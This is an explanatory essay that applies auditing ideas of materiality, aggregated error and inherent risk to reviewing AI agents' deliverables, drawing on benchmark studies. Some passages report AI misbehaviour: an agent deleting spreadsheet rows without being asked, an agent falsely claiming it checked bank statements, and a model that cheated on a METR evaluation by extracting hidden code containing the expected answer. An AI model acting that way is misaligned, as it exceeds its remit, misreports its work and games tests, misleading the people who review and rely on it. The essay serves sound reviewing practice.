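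The report omits that the lease requires the tenant to install a new ventilation system for 25,000 euros. Spread over a five-year lease, the cost is about 417 euros a month, so the shop would still clear 2,000 euros. The omission is material anyway, because any sensible owner would think hard about finding 25,000 euros before opening day. It would matter less if the landlord had already told her, since the cost would then be part of the total mix of information she had.

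Suppose the report cites a survey that does not exist. The error is probably material if the survey supports a claim that footfall on the street grows by 10% a year, and the agent used that growth to forecast sales. If the survey supports a remark about the history of sourdough, the owner's decision doesn't depend on it. In either case, the reviewer should check the other sources, because the agent may have mishandled those too.

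While reading the spreadsheet, the agent deleted, without being asked, twelve rows that it took for duplicates. The report happens to be correct, so the deletion is immaterial to the decision about the lease. But some of those rows were real sales, and the bakery's accountant uses the same spreadsheet for the tax return, so the deletion is material to the accountant. The reviewer therefore has to ask who else relies on anything the agent changed. For some actions, such as deleting records, a team may prefer to check every case, regardless of size.

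**An agent may falsely claim that it ran a check.** For example, it writes that it compared the sales figures with the bank statements when it did not, though the figures are correct. In Basic v. Levinson, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a false statement is not material if the fact it misrepresents is insignificant. Here, the owner would make the same decision about the lease with or without the comparison. But the reviewer must also decide how much to check, and one who skips the bank statements because the agent claims to have read them has relied on the false claim. The claim is therefore nearly always material to the reviewer, even when it is harmless to the owner.

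### Grading AI errors by consequence

Researchers who count AI errors often grade them by severity. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC did this for news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing and other criteria. Of these answers, 45% had at least one "significant issue", 31% had significant sourcing problems, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

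The journalists graded the answers by editorial standards, without a particular reader's decision in mind, so the 45% doesn't estimate how often a material error occurs. If a correct answer lacks a source, a reporter who plans to quote it can't rely on it, but someone who only wants to know whether the trains are running tomorrow can. The products were chat assistants from 2025, and current agents may do better or worse.

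*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) uses a test closer to the auditors'. Language models wrote notes from transcripts of medical consultations, and doctors marked the errors. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and "minor" otherwise. This definition involves both a user, the clinician who reads the note, and a decision, the diagnosis or treatment, though "could" is a lower bar than the "would" in TSC.

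| Type of error | Sentences examined | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.5%) | 84 (44% of errors) |
| Omitted content | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.5%) | 286 (17% of errors) |

An invented statement was more likely to be major than an omission, but omissions were so much more common that they produced more than three times as many major errors. Omissions are also harder to catch, because a doctor can question an odd sentence in the note but has to remember or replay the consultation to notice a missing one. The two types together accounted for 370 major errors in 450 notes, or about 0.8 per note, although the study deliberately tried different set-ups, some worse than others. Even an error rate of 1.5% per sentence can add up to a high rate for the whole deliverable.

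Any such figure depends on whether two graders would give the same error the same grade. The raw agreement rate can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two reviewers each call 20% of errors material. If they assigned the labels at random, they would still agree on 68% of errors, mostly because both chose "immaterial". Agreement of 80% is only modestly better than that. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.375, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A team can check its own agreement with little effort by having two people grade the same fifty errors separately. It should expect some disagreement even among experienced people, given how widely the thresholds in Vance's studies varied.

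### The Deloitte report

In 2025 the Australian government published a report by Deloitte on an automated system that penalises welfare recipients. The government had paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for it. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed in the new version that it had used a generative AI model, and agreed to refund part of the fee. It did not publicly confirm that the AI had caused the errors. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that the government department involved said the substance of the report stood and its recommendations had not changed.

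The department may be right. If Deloitte based its recommendations on examining the system itself, there would still be good reason to follow them without the false references. Individually, most of those references probably resemble the bakery's sourdough survey.

But unchanged recommendations are weak evidence that the errors were immaterial. The test in TSC was whether a reasonable reader would have given the fact real weight, and an official who learned that the report cited books that don't exist would probably have wanted to check its other claims before acting on it. The invented court quotation is the hardest error to dismiss as immaterial, because a government deciding how to penalise people needs to know what the courts have said. Deloitte and the department also both had an interest in leaving the recommendations unchanged. Munter warns about this kind of bias in companies that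 assess their own errors, and about arguments so broad that no error in a given part of a document could ever be material.

The false references were material to whether the government should have accepted the report without further checks, even if they may not have affected whether it should adopt a particular recommendation. A reviewer who finds an invented citation in an agent's report has to decide both whether the error changes a recommendation and whether the rest of the report needs more checking, and correcting the footnote deals with only the first decision.

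### Code and intermediate results

The bakery owner had one decision to make and could say what would change her mind. Much agent work has no such user. An agent may write a function that rounds prices to the nearest five cents, or clean a data file that three analysts will use next month for purposes they haven't chosen yet. If materiality depends on a decision and nobody knows the decision, the test seems impossible to apply.

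Auditors face a milder form of this problem. A company's accounts have thousands of readers, which is why CEAOB refers to users' *common* needs. But those readers mostly make a few kinds of decision, such as whether to buy, sell or lend. A rounding function can be used in much more varied ways.

One reply is to set materiality by the worst plausible use. Accountants do something similar when they assess a weakness in a company's controls. Munter explains that management has to consider how large a misstatement the weakness could allow, not just the error that occurred. Likewise, if the rounding function is currently used only to display estimated delivery costs but the team plans to use it for invoices, the reviewer should judge its errors as errors on invoices.

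A reviewer with enough imagination can make any error material. Somebody could conceivably copy the rounding function into a program that calculates drug doses, and if that possibility counted, every function would need the scrutiny given to hospital software. This would bring back the "might" that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected, and the team lead would again be treating all sixty code changes alike. So "plausible" has to exclude most of what is merely possible. A workable rule is to count uses that already exist, that somebody has planned, or that others could begin without further review. The reviewer can then weigh how likely each use is against how much damage the error would do there, as in Basic v. Levinson.

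For code inside one company, the reviewer can quickly settle much of this by searching for the programs that call the function. For a data file, the reviewer can ask the three analysts and adopt the strictest answer. The rule works least well for software that anyone can download, because strangers can start using it without telling anybody. There the best available guide is probably the documentation, because users can reasonably rely on what it promises.

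Uses also change after the review. A reviewer who approves the rounding function for displaying estimates can write that purpose next to the approval, so that a colleague who later wants to use it for invoices knows nobody has reviewed it for that purpose.

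## Adding up small errors

A reviewer who compares each error separately with the materiality threshold can pass every one and still accept a deliverable that is materially wrong. If the threshold is $100,000, eleven $10,000 errors that all inflate profit are each immaterial, but together they overstate it by $110,000. The reviewer has probably also missed some errors. According to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, an auditor who plans only to detect individually material misstatements overlooks the combined effect of smaller ones and leaves no margin for undetected misstatements. Auditors therefore also use two lower thresholds.

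### Performance materiality and the clearly trivial threshold

*Performance materiality* is a working threshold below materiality. Under the IAASB's international standard ISA 320, *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), auditors set it low enough that uncorrected and undetected misstatements together are unlikely to exceed materiality. The UK regulator, the FRC, and the Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, now call the chance that the combined misstatements exceed materiality *aggregation risk*. With materiality at $100,000 and performance materiality at $70,000, the auditor tests closely enough to find misstatements of $70,000, which leaves a $30,000 margin for misstatements that the tests miss or the company doesn't correct.

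The *clearly trivial threshold* is the amount below which an auditor does not have to record a misstatement. It comes from ISA 450, and FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) warns that "clearly trivial" does not mean "not material". Clearly trivial misstatements are of a wholly smaller order of magnitude than material ones, and they have to be inconsequential in total as well as individually. An auditor who is unsure whether a misstatement is clearly trivial has to record it.

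The definitions don't set a percentage for either threshold, but firms often set performance materiality at 50% to 75% of materiality and the clearly trivial threshold at around 5%. They tend to use the lower end of the performance materiality range when they expect many misstatements, for example with a new client or one whose accounts have been wrong before. The lower end is probably also right for work by an agent with no track record on the task.

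### Forty errors in a ledger

Suppose an agent posts a company's 2,000 ledger entries for one month, worth $10 million in total. Materiality is $100,000, performance materiality is $70,000 and the clearly trivial threshold is $5,000. The agent gets 40 entries wrong by $4,000 each. Each error is below the clearly trivial threshold, so a reviewer who applies the threshold mechanically records none of them.

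The total effect on profit depends on which way the errors run:

| Errors that overstate profit | Errors that understate it | Net overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | $0 |
| 25 | 15 | $40,000 |
| 30 | 10 | $80,000 |
| 33 | 7 | $104,000 |
| 40 | 0 | $160,000 |

If each error is equally likely to go either way, most of them cancel out. The typical net error grows only with the square root of the number of errors, so it is $4,000 × √40, or about $25,000. The chance of a net error above $100,000 is roughly one in 24,000. If all forty errors go the same way, the ledger is wrong by $160,000, but thirty-three out of forty are enough to make the total material.

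An agent's errors may well push a total in the same direction, because one misunderstanding can affect many entries. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, includes cases in which agents entered a full monthly salary for staff twice a month. This error lowers profit on every payday, whereas a mistyped digit can raise or lower it. Misreadings like the salary error and poor professional judgment accounted for 85% of frontier agents' failed attempts, and errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet accounted for 13%.

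The $5,000 line was therefore wrong for this ledger. Auditors may use such a line only if they expect the errors below it to be negligible in total, and twenty errors of $5,000 add up to $100,000. A careful bookkeeper posting 200 entries may be unlikely to make that many small errors, but an agent that posts 2,000 entries and gets 2% of them wrong will make forty. The reviewer could lower the line, but it usually makes more sense to group errors with the same cause before comparing them with any threshold, so that forty wrong entries from one misread instruction count as a single error of $160,000.

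Cancelling out also helps only the people who use the total. If the forty entries are customer invoices, and half the customers paid $4,000 too much while the other half paid $4,000 too little, profit is correct but all forty invoices are wrong. Auditors limit offsetting for a similar reason. The FRC considers it unlikely that other misstatements can offset one that is material by itself. If revenue and expenses are both $120,000 too high, profit is correct, but anyone who wants to know how much the company sells sees a materially wrong figure. Offsetting within one account may be acceptable, but the auditor must first consider what other errors the account may contain.

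### Listing and projecting errors

Auditors list the misstatements they find, except the clearly trivial ones, and ask management to correct them. At the end, they judge whether the uncorrected misstatements are material, individually or together. The FRC suggests sorting misstatements into three kinds. *Factual* misstatements are beyond doubt. *Judgmental* misstatements arise when the auditor finds management's estimate or choice of accounting method unreasonable. *Projected* misstatements are the auditor's best estimate of the misstatements in a whole population, based on the errors in a sample.

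Projection can turn a small finding into a large one. Suppose the reviewer checks 100 of the 2,000 entries, worth $400,000 in total, and finds two of the $4,000 errors. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large accounting firms and found two common methods. *Ratio projection* applies the error rate in money, $8,000 out of $400,000 or 2%, to the whole $10 million ledger, which gives $200,000. *Difference projection* applies the average error per entry, $8,000 over 100 entries or $80, to all 2,000 entries, which gives $160,000. The ratio estimate is too high here because the sampled entries were smaller than average. One of the six firms calculates both figures and uses the larger, which seems sensible when the estimate rests on only two errors.

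A reviewer who applied the $5,000 line to the two sampled errors would have discarded both and projected nothing, so the line makes sense only after projection. One survey respondent reported that audit teams sometimes make this mistake, failing to project an error because it looks small in the sample. Another said that most auditors can't recalculate the projection by hand.

Teams can also skip projection by calling an error a one-off. All six firms generally require projection, but their policies on exceptions varied widely. One firm prohibited exceptions, while at another, teams treated errors as isolated in somewhat less than half of the cases and didn't have to consult anyone outside the team. With agent work, the reviewer can often test the claim that an error happened only once. If the two errors come from applying a discount twice, a search for doubled discounts may find all forty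 within minutes. The reviewer then has a factual error of $160,000 and doesn't need an estimate.

Suppose the agent corrects all forty. FRC requires auditors to test again after management has made such corrections, and a reviewer should do the same. The list for the month then looks like this:

| Remaining error | Kind | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's invoice entered twice | Factual | −$12,000 |
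| Too little set aside for customers who won't pay | Judgmental | +$45,000 |
| Sales entered a month early, estimated from a sample | Projected | +$50,000 |
| Total | | +$83,000 |

No single item comes close to $100,000, but the total leaves only $17,000 for undetected errors. Under the FRC's standard, the auditor must consider whether to change the plan when the total approaches materiality. The reviewer could look for more errors or ask for corrections. The duplicate invoice is the easiest to correct, but deleting it alone raises the overstatement to $95,000, because it was offsetting part of the other errors. Correcting the amount set aside for unpaid bills as well brings the total down to $50,000.

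The FRC also requires auditors to document the threshold below which they treated misstatements as trivial, every misstatement on the list and whether it was corrected, and the reasons for their conclusion. A reviewer of agent work can keep the same record in a few lines. If the same agent posts next month's entries, the reviewer can use the list to see which of last month's errors are still in the books.

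### Dividing materiality among parts

When a large company consists of several businesses, its auditors have to decide how large an error they can tolerate in each. A team has the same problem when it divides a job among several agents. Suppose a group has four subsidiaries of equal size, an agent keeps the ledger of each, and materiality for the group is $100,000.

If each reviewer uses the full $100,000 threshold, four errors just under it can add up to almost $400,000. Giving each subsidiary a threshold of $25,000 prevents this for the errors the reviewers know about. But the amount of testing is roughly inversely proportional to the threshold, so this takes about four times as much work. If errors in the four ledgers are independent and equally likely to be overstatements or understatements, their typical total is only twice the typical error in one ledger, and a threshold of $50,000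 each may be enough.

In *Group Audits, Group-Level Controls, and Component Materiality*, Stewart and Kinney (2013) used a Bayesian model to derive each part's threshold from the assurance the auditor wants for the whole group, taking into account controls that cover the entire group. A reviewer of agent work can rarely supply the inputs for such a model, but can ask whether the parts are likely to go wrong together. Four different bookkeepers might justify a threshold of about $50,000 each, but $25,000 is safer for four copies of one agent with the same instructions, because they are closer to a single bookkeeper.

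### Books that drift

Errors can also add up over time, because each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. FRC notes that immaterial misstatements left over from earlier periods may become material in the current period.

AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the research company Penrose, measured how small errors add up in bookkeeping. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), language models kept a real software company's books using one year of its financial data, and Penrose compared their balances with a human accountant's. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models put some transactions in the wrong category and entered others before they had correctly interpreted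 the source data. They then had trouble correcting these mistakes and introduced new ones.

The drift was larger than simple addition would produce. Twelve monthly errors of 1% would total about 12% if they all ran in the same direction, and about 3.5% if their directions were random. So the later months were probably worse than the first, which fits Penrose's description of compounding errors. A reviewer who checked only the first month would have had good reason to trust the models, but that trust would have been misplaced by the end of the year.

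That study covered one company, and the models it tested are now old. The newer accounting tests don't repeat its design. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 160 tasks in ten invented companies, each stopped at a month-end close. The best model met 56.4% of the grading criteria. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts, though one completed 21.5% correctly at least once. The tasks are separate, so the scores show that current models still make many accounting errors, but not whether those errors build up. The criteria also count equally, however much money is involved.

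*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that a total can be wrong even when the entries behind it are right. Six models turned invoices, bank statements and other documents into ledger entries and then into a balance sheet. One of them, DeepSeek Chat, reported a balance sheet that was correct to the cent in 6.7% of cases. When ordinary software added up the same model's entries, the balance sheet was correct in 47.3% of cases. Many of the failures may have been immaterial, since an error of one cent counted as a failure. Still, a team should have accounting software do the adding, which takes little effort and removes this class of errors.

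The closest newer test of drift covers documents in general. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields, including an accounting ledger. For example, a model would split the ledger into separate files by expense type and then merge them again, which should restore the original. After ten such round trips, three leading models of the time had corrupted 25% of the content on average.

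But about 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, each of which removed at least a tenth of the score in one round trip. Roughly half of Claude Opus 4.6's runs had no such failure. A running list of small errors would therefore have missed most of the damage. The test involved no review between edits, so it doesn't show how much a simple check would have caught. A reviewer can compare the number of entries and their total value before and after each edit, which takes seconds and would expose many of the large failures. For a ledger that an agent keeps for a year, both this comparison and a running list of small errors seem worthwhile.

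### Errors without a common unit

This arithmetic depends on measuring every error in money, which lets an auditor add a $4,000 error in rent to a $4,000 error in sales. Errors in code and prose have no single common unit, though some substitutes work for particular kinds of error.

Small losses of reader time can be added up. Suppose an agent writes instructions for 200 employees, and each of forty unclear sentences delays each reader by twenty seconds. Together they waste 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. If an editor can fix them in two hours, the editing is worthwhile, even though no single sentence seems worth fixing. Small increases in computing time can also add up. Ten code changes that each slow a page by 15 milliseconds may slow it by 150 milliseconds in total, so a team can set a limit for the page and a lower working limit for each change.

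Error counts are easier to collect but don't reflect how serious each error is. *Defects per release* can show whether an agent's code is getting better or worse, but a crooked icon and a lost payment each count as one defect. *Corrections per page* has the same weakness, since a report with one correction on every page may be sounder than a report with a single false conclusion. Both measures are useful for comparing similar deliverables over time, but not much use for deciding whether to accept a particular one.

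Weights can improve a count. To score an edited recipe, Laban and colleagues gave 40% of the weight to the ingredients, 40% to the steps and 20% to the tips. They tested whether their scores responded in proportion to lost or corrupted content, and a team could do something similar for a type of document it produces often. The weights still depend on who is reading, because one missing ingredient matters more to someone with a nut allergy than everything else in the recipe.

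Many errors can't reasonably be measured on the same scale. No number of misspelt names is equivalent to a leaked password, and an invented court quotation is still harmful in a well-written report. Auditors have the same difficulty with errors in words. The FRC accepts that misstatements which matter because of their nature or circumstances can't be added together as amounts can, but it still requires auditors to judge them collectively. It suggests asking whether the errors are persistent or pervasive, and whether several concern the same matter.

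As with the ledger, a reviewer can usefully check whether errors run the same way, even when there is nothing to add up. Suppose an agent summarises the evidence on a medicine. It rounds a 4.6% risk of side effects down to 4%, writes "some patients" where the source has "a third of patients", and leaves out a warning about alcohol. A reviewer might excuse any one of these errors, but all three make the medicine look safer.

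The margin for undetected errors is harder to replace. Without a total, the reviewer has no amount to take 70% of, and so can't set performance materiality or calculate how much room is left. The best substitute is probably to treat the errors already found as a warning of others. If the first ten pages of a report contain six mistakes, the reviewer should expect more in the next ten and read those pages before accepting the report.

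## Estimating how likely an agent is to err

Auditors assess inherent risk before they test anything. A reviewer of agent work would similarly like to know, before opening a deliverable, how likely it is to contain a material error. The reviewer can estimate this from the length of the task, the agent's own forecast, measurable features of the finished work, and a record of the agent's past errors on similar tasks. The record is the best of these where a team has one, but a usable error rate requires about a hundred cases of one kind of task.

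### Task length

Agents fail at long tasks more often than at short ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with the *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The human time is a measure of difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

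METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred software tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a *logistic curve* to the results, an S-shaped curve that runs from nearly certain success on very short tasks to nearly certain failure on very long ones. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. As a formula:

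Chance of failure = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by a factor of e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6, so the factor is about 1.8.

Two published points are enough to draw the curve for one model. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic built, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and Blockchain News gives its 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes. At 80% success the odds of failure are 1 to 4, and there are about 2.37 doublings between 3.1 hours and 16 hours. That makes β equal to ln 4 / 2.37, or 0.59, and gives these failure rates if the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours:

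| Task length for a person | Chance that the agent fails |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5% |
| 1 hour | 9% |
| 2 hours | 15% |
| 4 hours | 24% |
| 8 hours | 36% |
| 16 hours | 50% |

If these were rates of material error, a reviewer could use them directly in the audit formula. With acceptable audit risk set at 5% and an automated check that misses half of the errors, the reviewer could miss up to 68% of the remaining errors on two-hour tasks but only 28% on eight-hour tasks.

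The inputs are uncertain, but this changes the estimates only modestly. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 16-hour figure for the 50% horizon is a lower bound. If the true figure were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the chance of failure on an eight-hour task would fall from 36% to 31%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours, which would lower the chance of failure on a two-hour task from 15% to 11%.

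The shape of the curve is a larger problem. METR (2026), in a note by one of the original paper's main authors, explains that the 80% horizon isn't independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. *How to game the METR plot* gives an example of a poor fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon came out at 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If most of the team lead's sixty code changes are jobs of that size, their length is almost no help in deciding which ones to read.

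Failure rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The group's 50% failure rate was therefore wrong for most of the individual tasks.

### From failed tasks to material errors

An agent can fail a benchmark task without making a material error, for example when one obscure test fails over something no user would notice. It can also pass every test and leave code that the next engineer can't maintain. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when software scores it, so the second problem is probably common.

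Cheating makes the difference especially large. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on what METR did with such attempts. The last column below applies a β of 0.6 to each estimate:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Chance of failing an eight-hour task |
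|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 43% |
| Discard | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 13% |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Less than 5% |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The first row is the most sensible for inherent risk, because an agent that copies the expected answer hasn't built what the user asked for, and it is also METR's standard treatment. But the prompt and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so a team's own rate may differ.

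Estimates of how long a task takes can also mislead. METR's professionals start without knowing the codebase, whereas an engineer who estimates two hours for a job in their own code is relying on years of familiarity. If a newcomer would need eight hours, the table's figure for the job is 36%, not the 15% for a two-hour task. The kind of task matters even more. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, than for software. By that ratio, a 16-hour horizon in software would correspond to 10 to 24 minutes in visual computer use.

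Figures from real work are considerably worse than the curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Those are failure rates of 54% and 65%, compared with 15% to 24% and 24% to 36% on the Mythos curve. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks are different. Naam, who is arguing against forecasts of rapid AI progress, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, which raises it, so the gap would be wider without the adjustment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard that the research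 organisation Epoch AI sets for its employees.

A reviewer can reasonably use length to rank tasks of the same kind if the tasks take longer than about half an hour. The percentages are much less trustworthy and are probably too low for ordinary work.

### Asking the agent

A team could also ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success at one of three stages. Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch.

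The forecasts were far too high. After seeing the patch, the GPT agent predicted 73% success on average, but its actual rate was 35%. Gemini predicted 77% and achieved 22%, while Claude predicted 61% and achieved 27%.

A team could correct for this if it were the only problem. An agent that always forecasts 73% and succeeds 35% of the time is as informative as one that always forecasts 35%. The reviewer also needs *discrimination*, meaning that failed work gets lower forecasts than successful work. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

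| Model | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after the work, when asked to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

These scores are only a little better than chance. Suppose a reviewer has 100 GPT patches, 65 of them faulty, and time to read the 50 with the lowest forecasts. If the forecasts for good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.58 means those 50 would include about 35 of the faulty patches, compared with 32 or 33 if the reviewer picked 50 at random.

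All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than after it. With 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the agent and distracts it from the difficulty of the task. Watching the work in progress didn't help much either. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on the tasks that succeeded as on those that failed.

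Asking the agent to look for bugs made the forecasts less overconfident. In one task, a patch added one line so that a library catalogue would return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewing agent gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The agent looking for bugs found that another part of the code would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Across all models, the share of failed patches given a forecast of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%.

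For GPT, the search for bugs mostly lowered forecasts for good and bad patches alike. Rescaling the ordinary forecasts to match past results would have corrected their level better at no extra cost, while the search raised the cost per patch from 23 to 52 cents. For Claude and Gemini, the search may have added real information. Asking several models is not a simple remedy, because they often gave the same wrong forecast.

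### Training the agent to predict failure

Training may improve agents' forecasts of their own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely it was to finish the task. Most of the experiments used a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that states 70% receives 0.91 if it succeeds and 0.51 if it fails. An agent earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success.

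In three simulated environments (household chores, text games and online shopping), the AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. The agent's most confident steps were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to belong to a successful attempt. If forecasts for code changes reached an AUROC of 0.85, the reviewer with 100 patches would find about 44 of the 65 faulty ones by reading the 50 ranked most likely to be faulty.

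Part of the improvement may come from step number and output length. Hathidara found that these two alone gave AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86, matching or beating the trained agent in two of the three environments. Both can often be read from the agent's log, so a team could check whether its own failed runs tend to be longer. With the effect of both removed, the trained agent still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, so it had also learned something else.

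It mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This skill is useful for assessing inherent risk, because a team can act on the forecast before the work starts by splitting a hard task or giving it to a person. The forecast is less useful for deciding whether to accept a particular deliverable, because the same agent can do a task safely seven times and cause damage on the eighth.

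These were small models in simulated environments, so the method may not work as well for a current agent editing a company's accounts. Training may also push the forecasts back up if developers reward an agent for having its work accepted and reviewers read confident work less closely.

### Features of a code change

Software engineers were predicting which changes would contain bugs long before AI agents wrote code. In *defect prediction*, they take past changes, labeled by whether bugs were later found in them, and use a statistical model to find features that the faulty ones share. These often include the number of lines and files changed, how often those files have had bugs before, and how well the author knows them. A computer can collect all of these before a reviewer opens the change.

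Meta uses a related method called Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a proposed code change is to cause a serious incident for users. The company can hold back high-scoring changes at sensitive times. The score is closer to what auditors call inherent risk than a general bug forecast is, because it covers only errors with serious consequences.

A score doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose six of the team lead's sixty code changes contain a material error, and a model flags twelve changes, including four of the six. Inherent risk is then 33% for a flagged change and about 4% for the others, instead of 10% for all of them. The team lead should read the flagged changes first, but two of the six changes with errors are among the forty-eight the model didn't flag.

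These models have some problems when applied to agents. The author's experience is a sensible feature when the author is a person, but it has no obvious meaning for an agent that starts every task afresh. A model trained on people's changes may also associate neat formatting or thorough comments with care, but agents can produce both in code that doesn't work. The size of a change can be misleading too. The faulty library patch was one line long, and an agent that splits a risky change into five small ones may get a lower risk score for each without making the code safer.

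Even a feature that seems certain to predict errors may not. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. The METR author who mentions this result expected price to be a decent proxy for hours of work, and doesn't know why there was no correlation. A team should therefore test any risk score on its own agents' past changes before relying on it.

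### A record of past errors

The most direct method is to count past errors. A team records the kind of task for each deliverable it reviews and whether the deliverable had a material error. The share of deliverables with material errors for each kind of task is then the estimate for the next deliverable of that kind.

Separating the kinds of task matters because error rates differ widely between them. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single average would lead reviewers to check too much of the monitoring work and too little of the code. Agents' pass rates also vary widely across audit workpapers.

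The number of cases limits how finely a team can divide its work. Suppose 20% of the deliverables of one kind have contained a material error. The table gives the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate, and the acceptable detection risk at each end of it, with audit risk at 5% and control risk at 50%:

| Cases | Errors found | Likely range of inherent risk | Acceptable detection risk |
|---|---|---|---|
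| 10 | 2 | 3% to 56% | 18% to no review at all |
| 50 | 10 | 10% to 34% | 30% to almost 100% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% | 34% to 79% |
| 200 | 40 | 15% to 26% | 38% to 68% |

Ten cases are nearly useless for estimating an agent's error rate. A hundred are enough to distinguish a kind of task with a 20% error rate from one with a 40% rate, which is probably as much precision as a reviewer needs to decide what to read first. Going from 100 to 200 cases narrows the range of plausible error rates by only about a third.

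The lower the error rate a team wants to establish, the more deliverables it has to check. If it finds no errors in 59 deliverables, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, it needs about 300 without an error. METR gives the same number for measuring 99% reliability, and adds that the tasks would have to be highly diverse and almost free of scoring mistakes. Three hundred reconciliations for one client wouldn't be diverse enough to cover a new client with accounts in another currency.

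By the time a team has enough cases, the agent may have changed. If a team makes sixty code changes a week, spread evenly over five kinds of task, it needs more than eight weeks to collect a hundred cases of each kind. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so a rate estimated in spring would have been out of date by autumn. People also change what they delegate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same figures, includes OpenAI's warning that employees may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If they moved on to harder tasks, the recorded success rate would understate the improvement.

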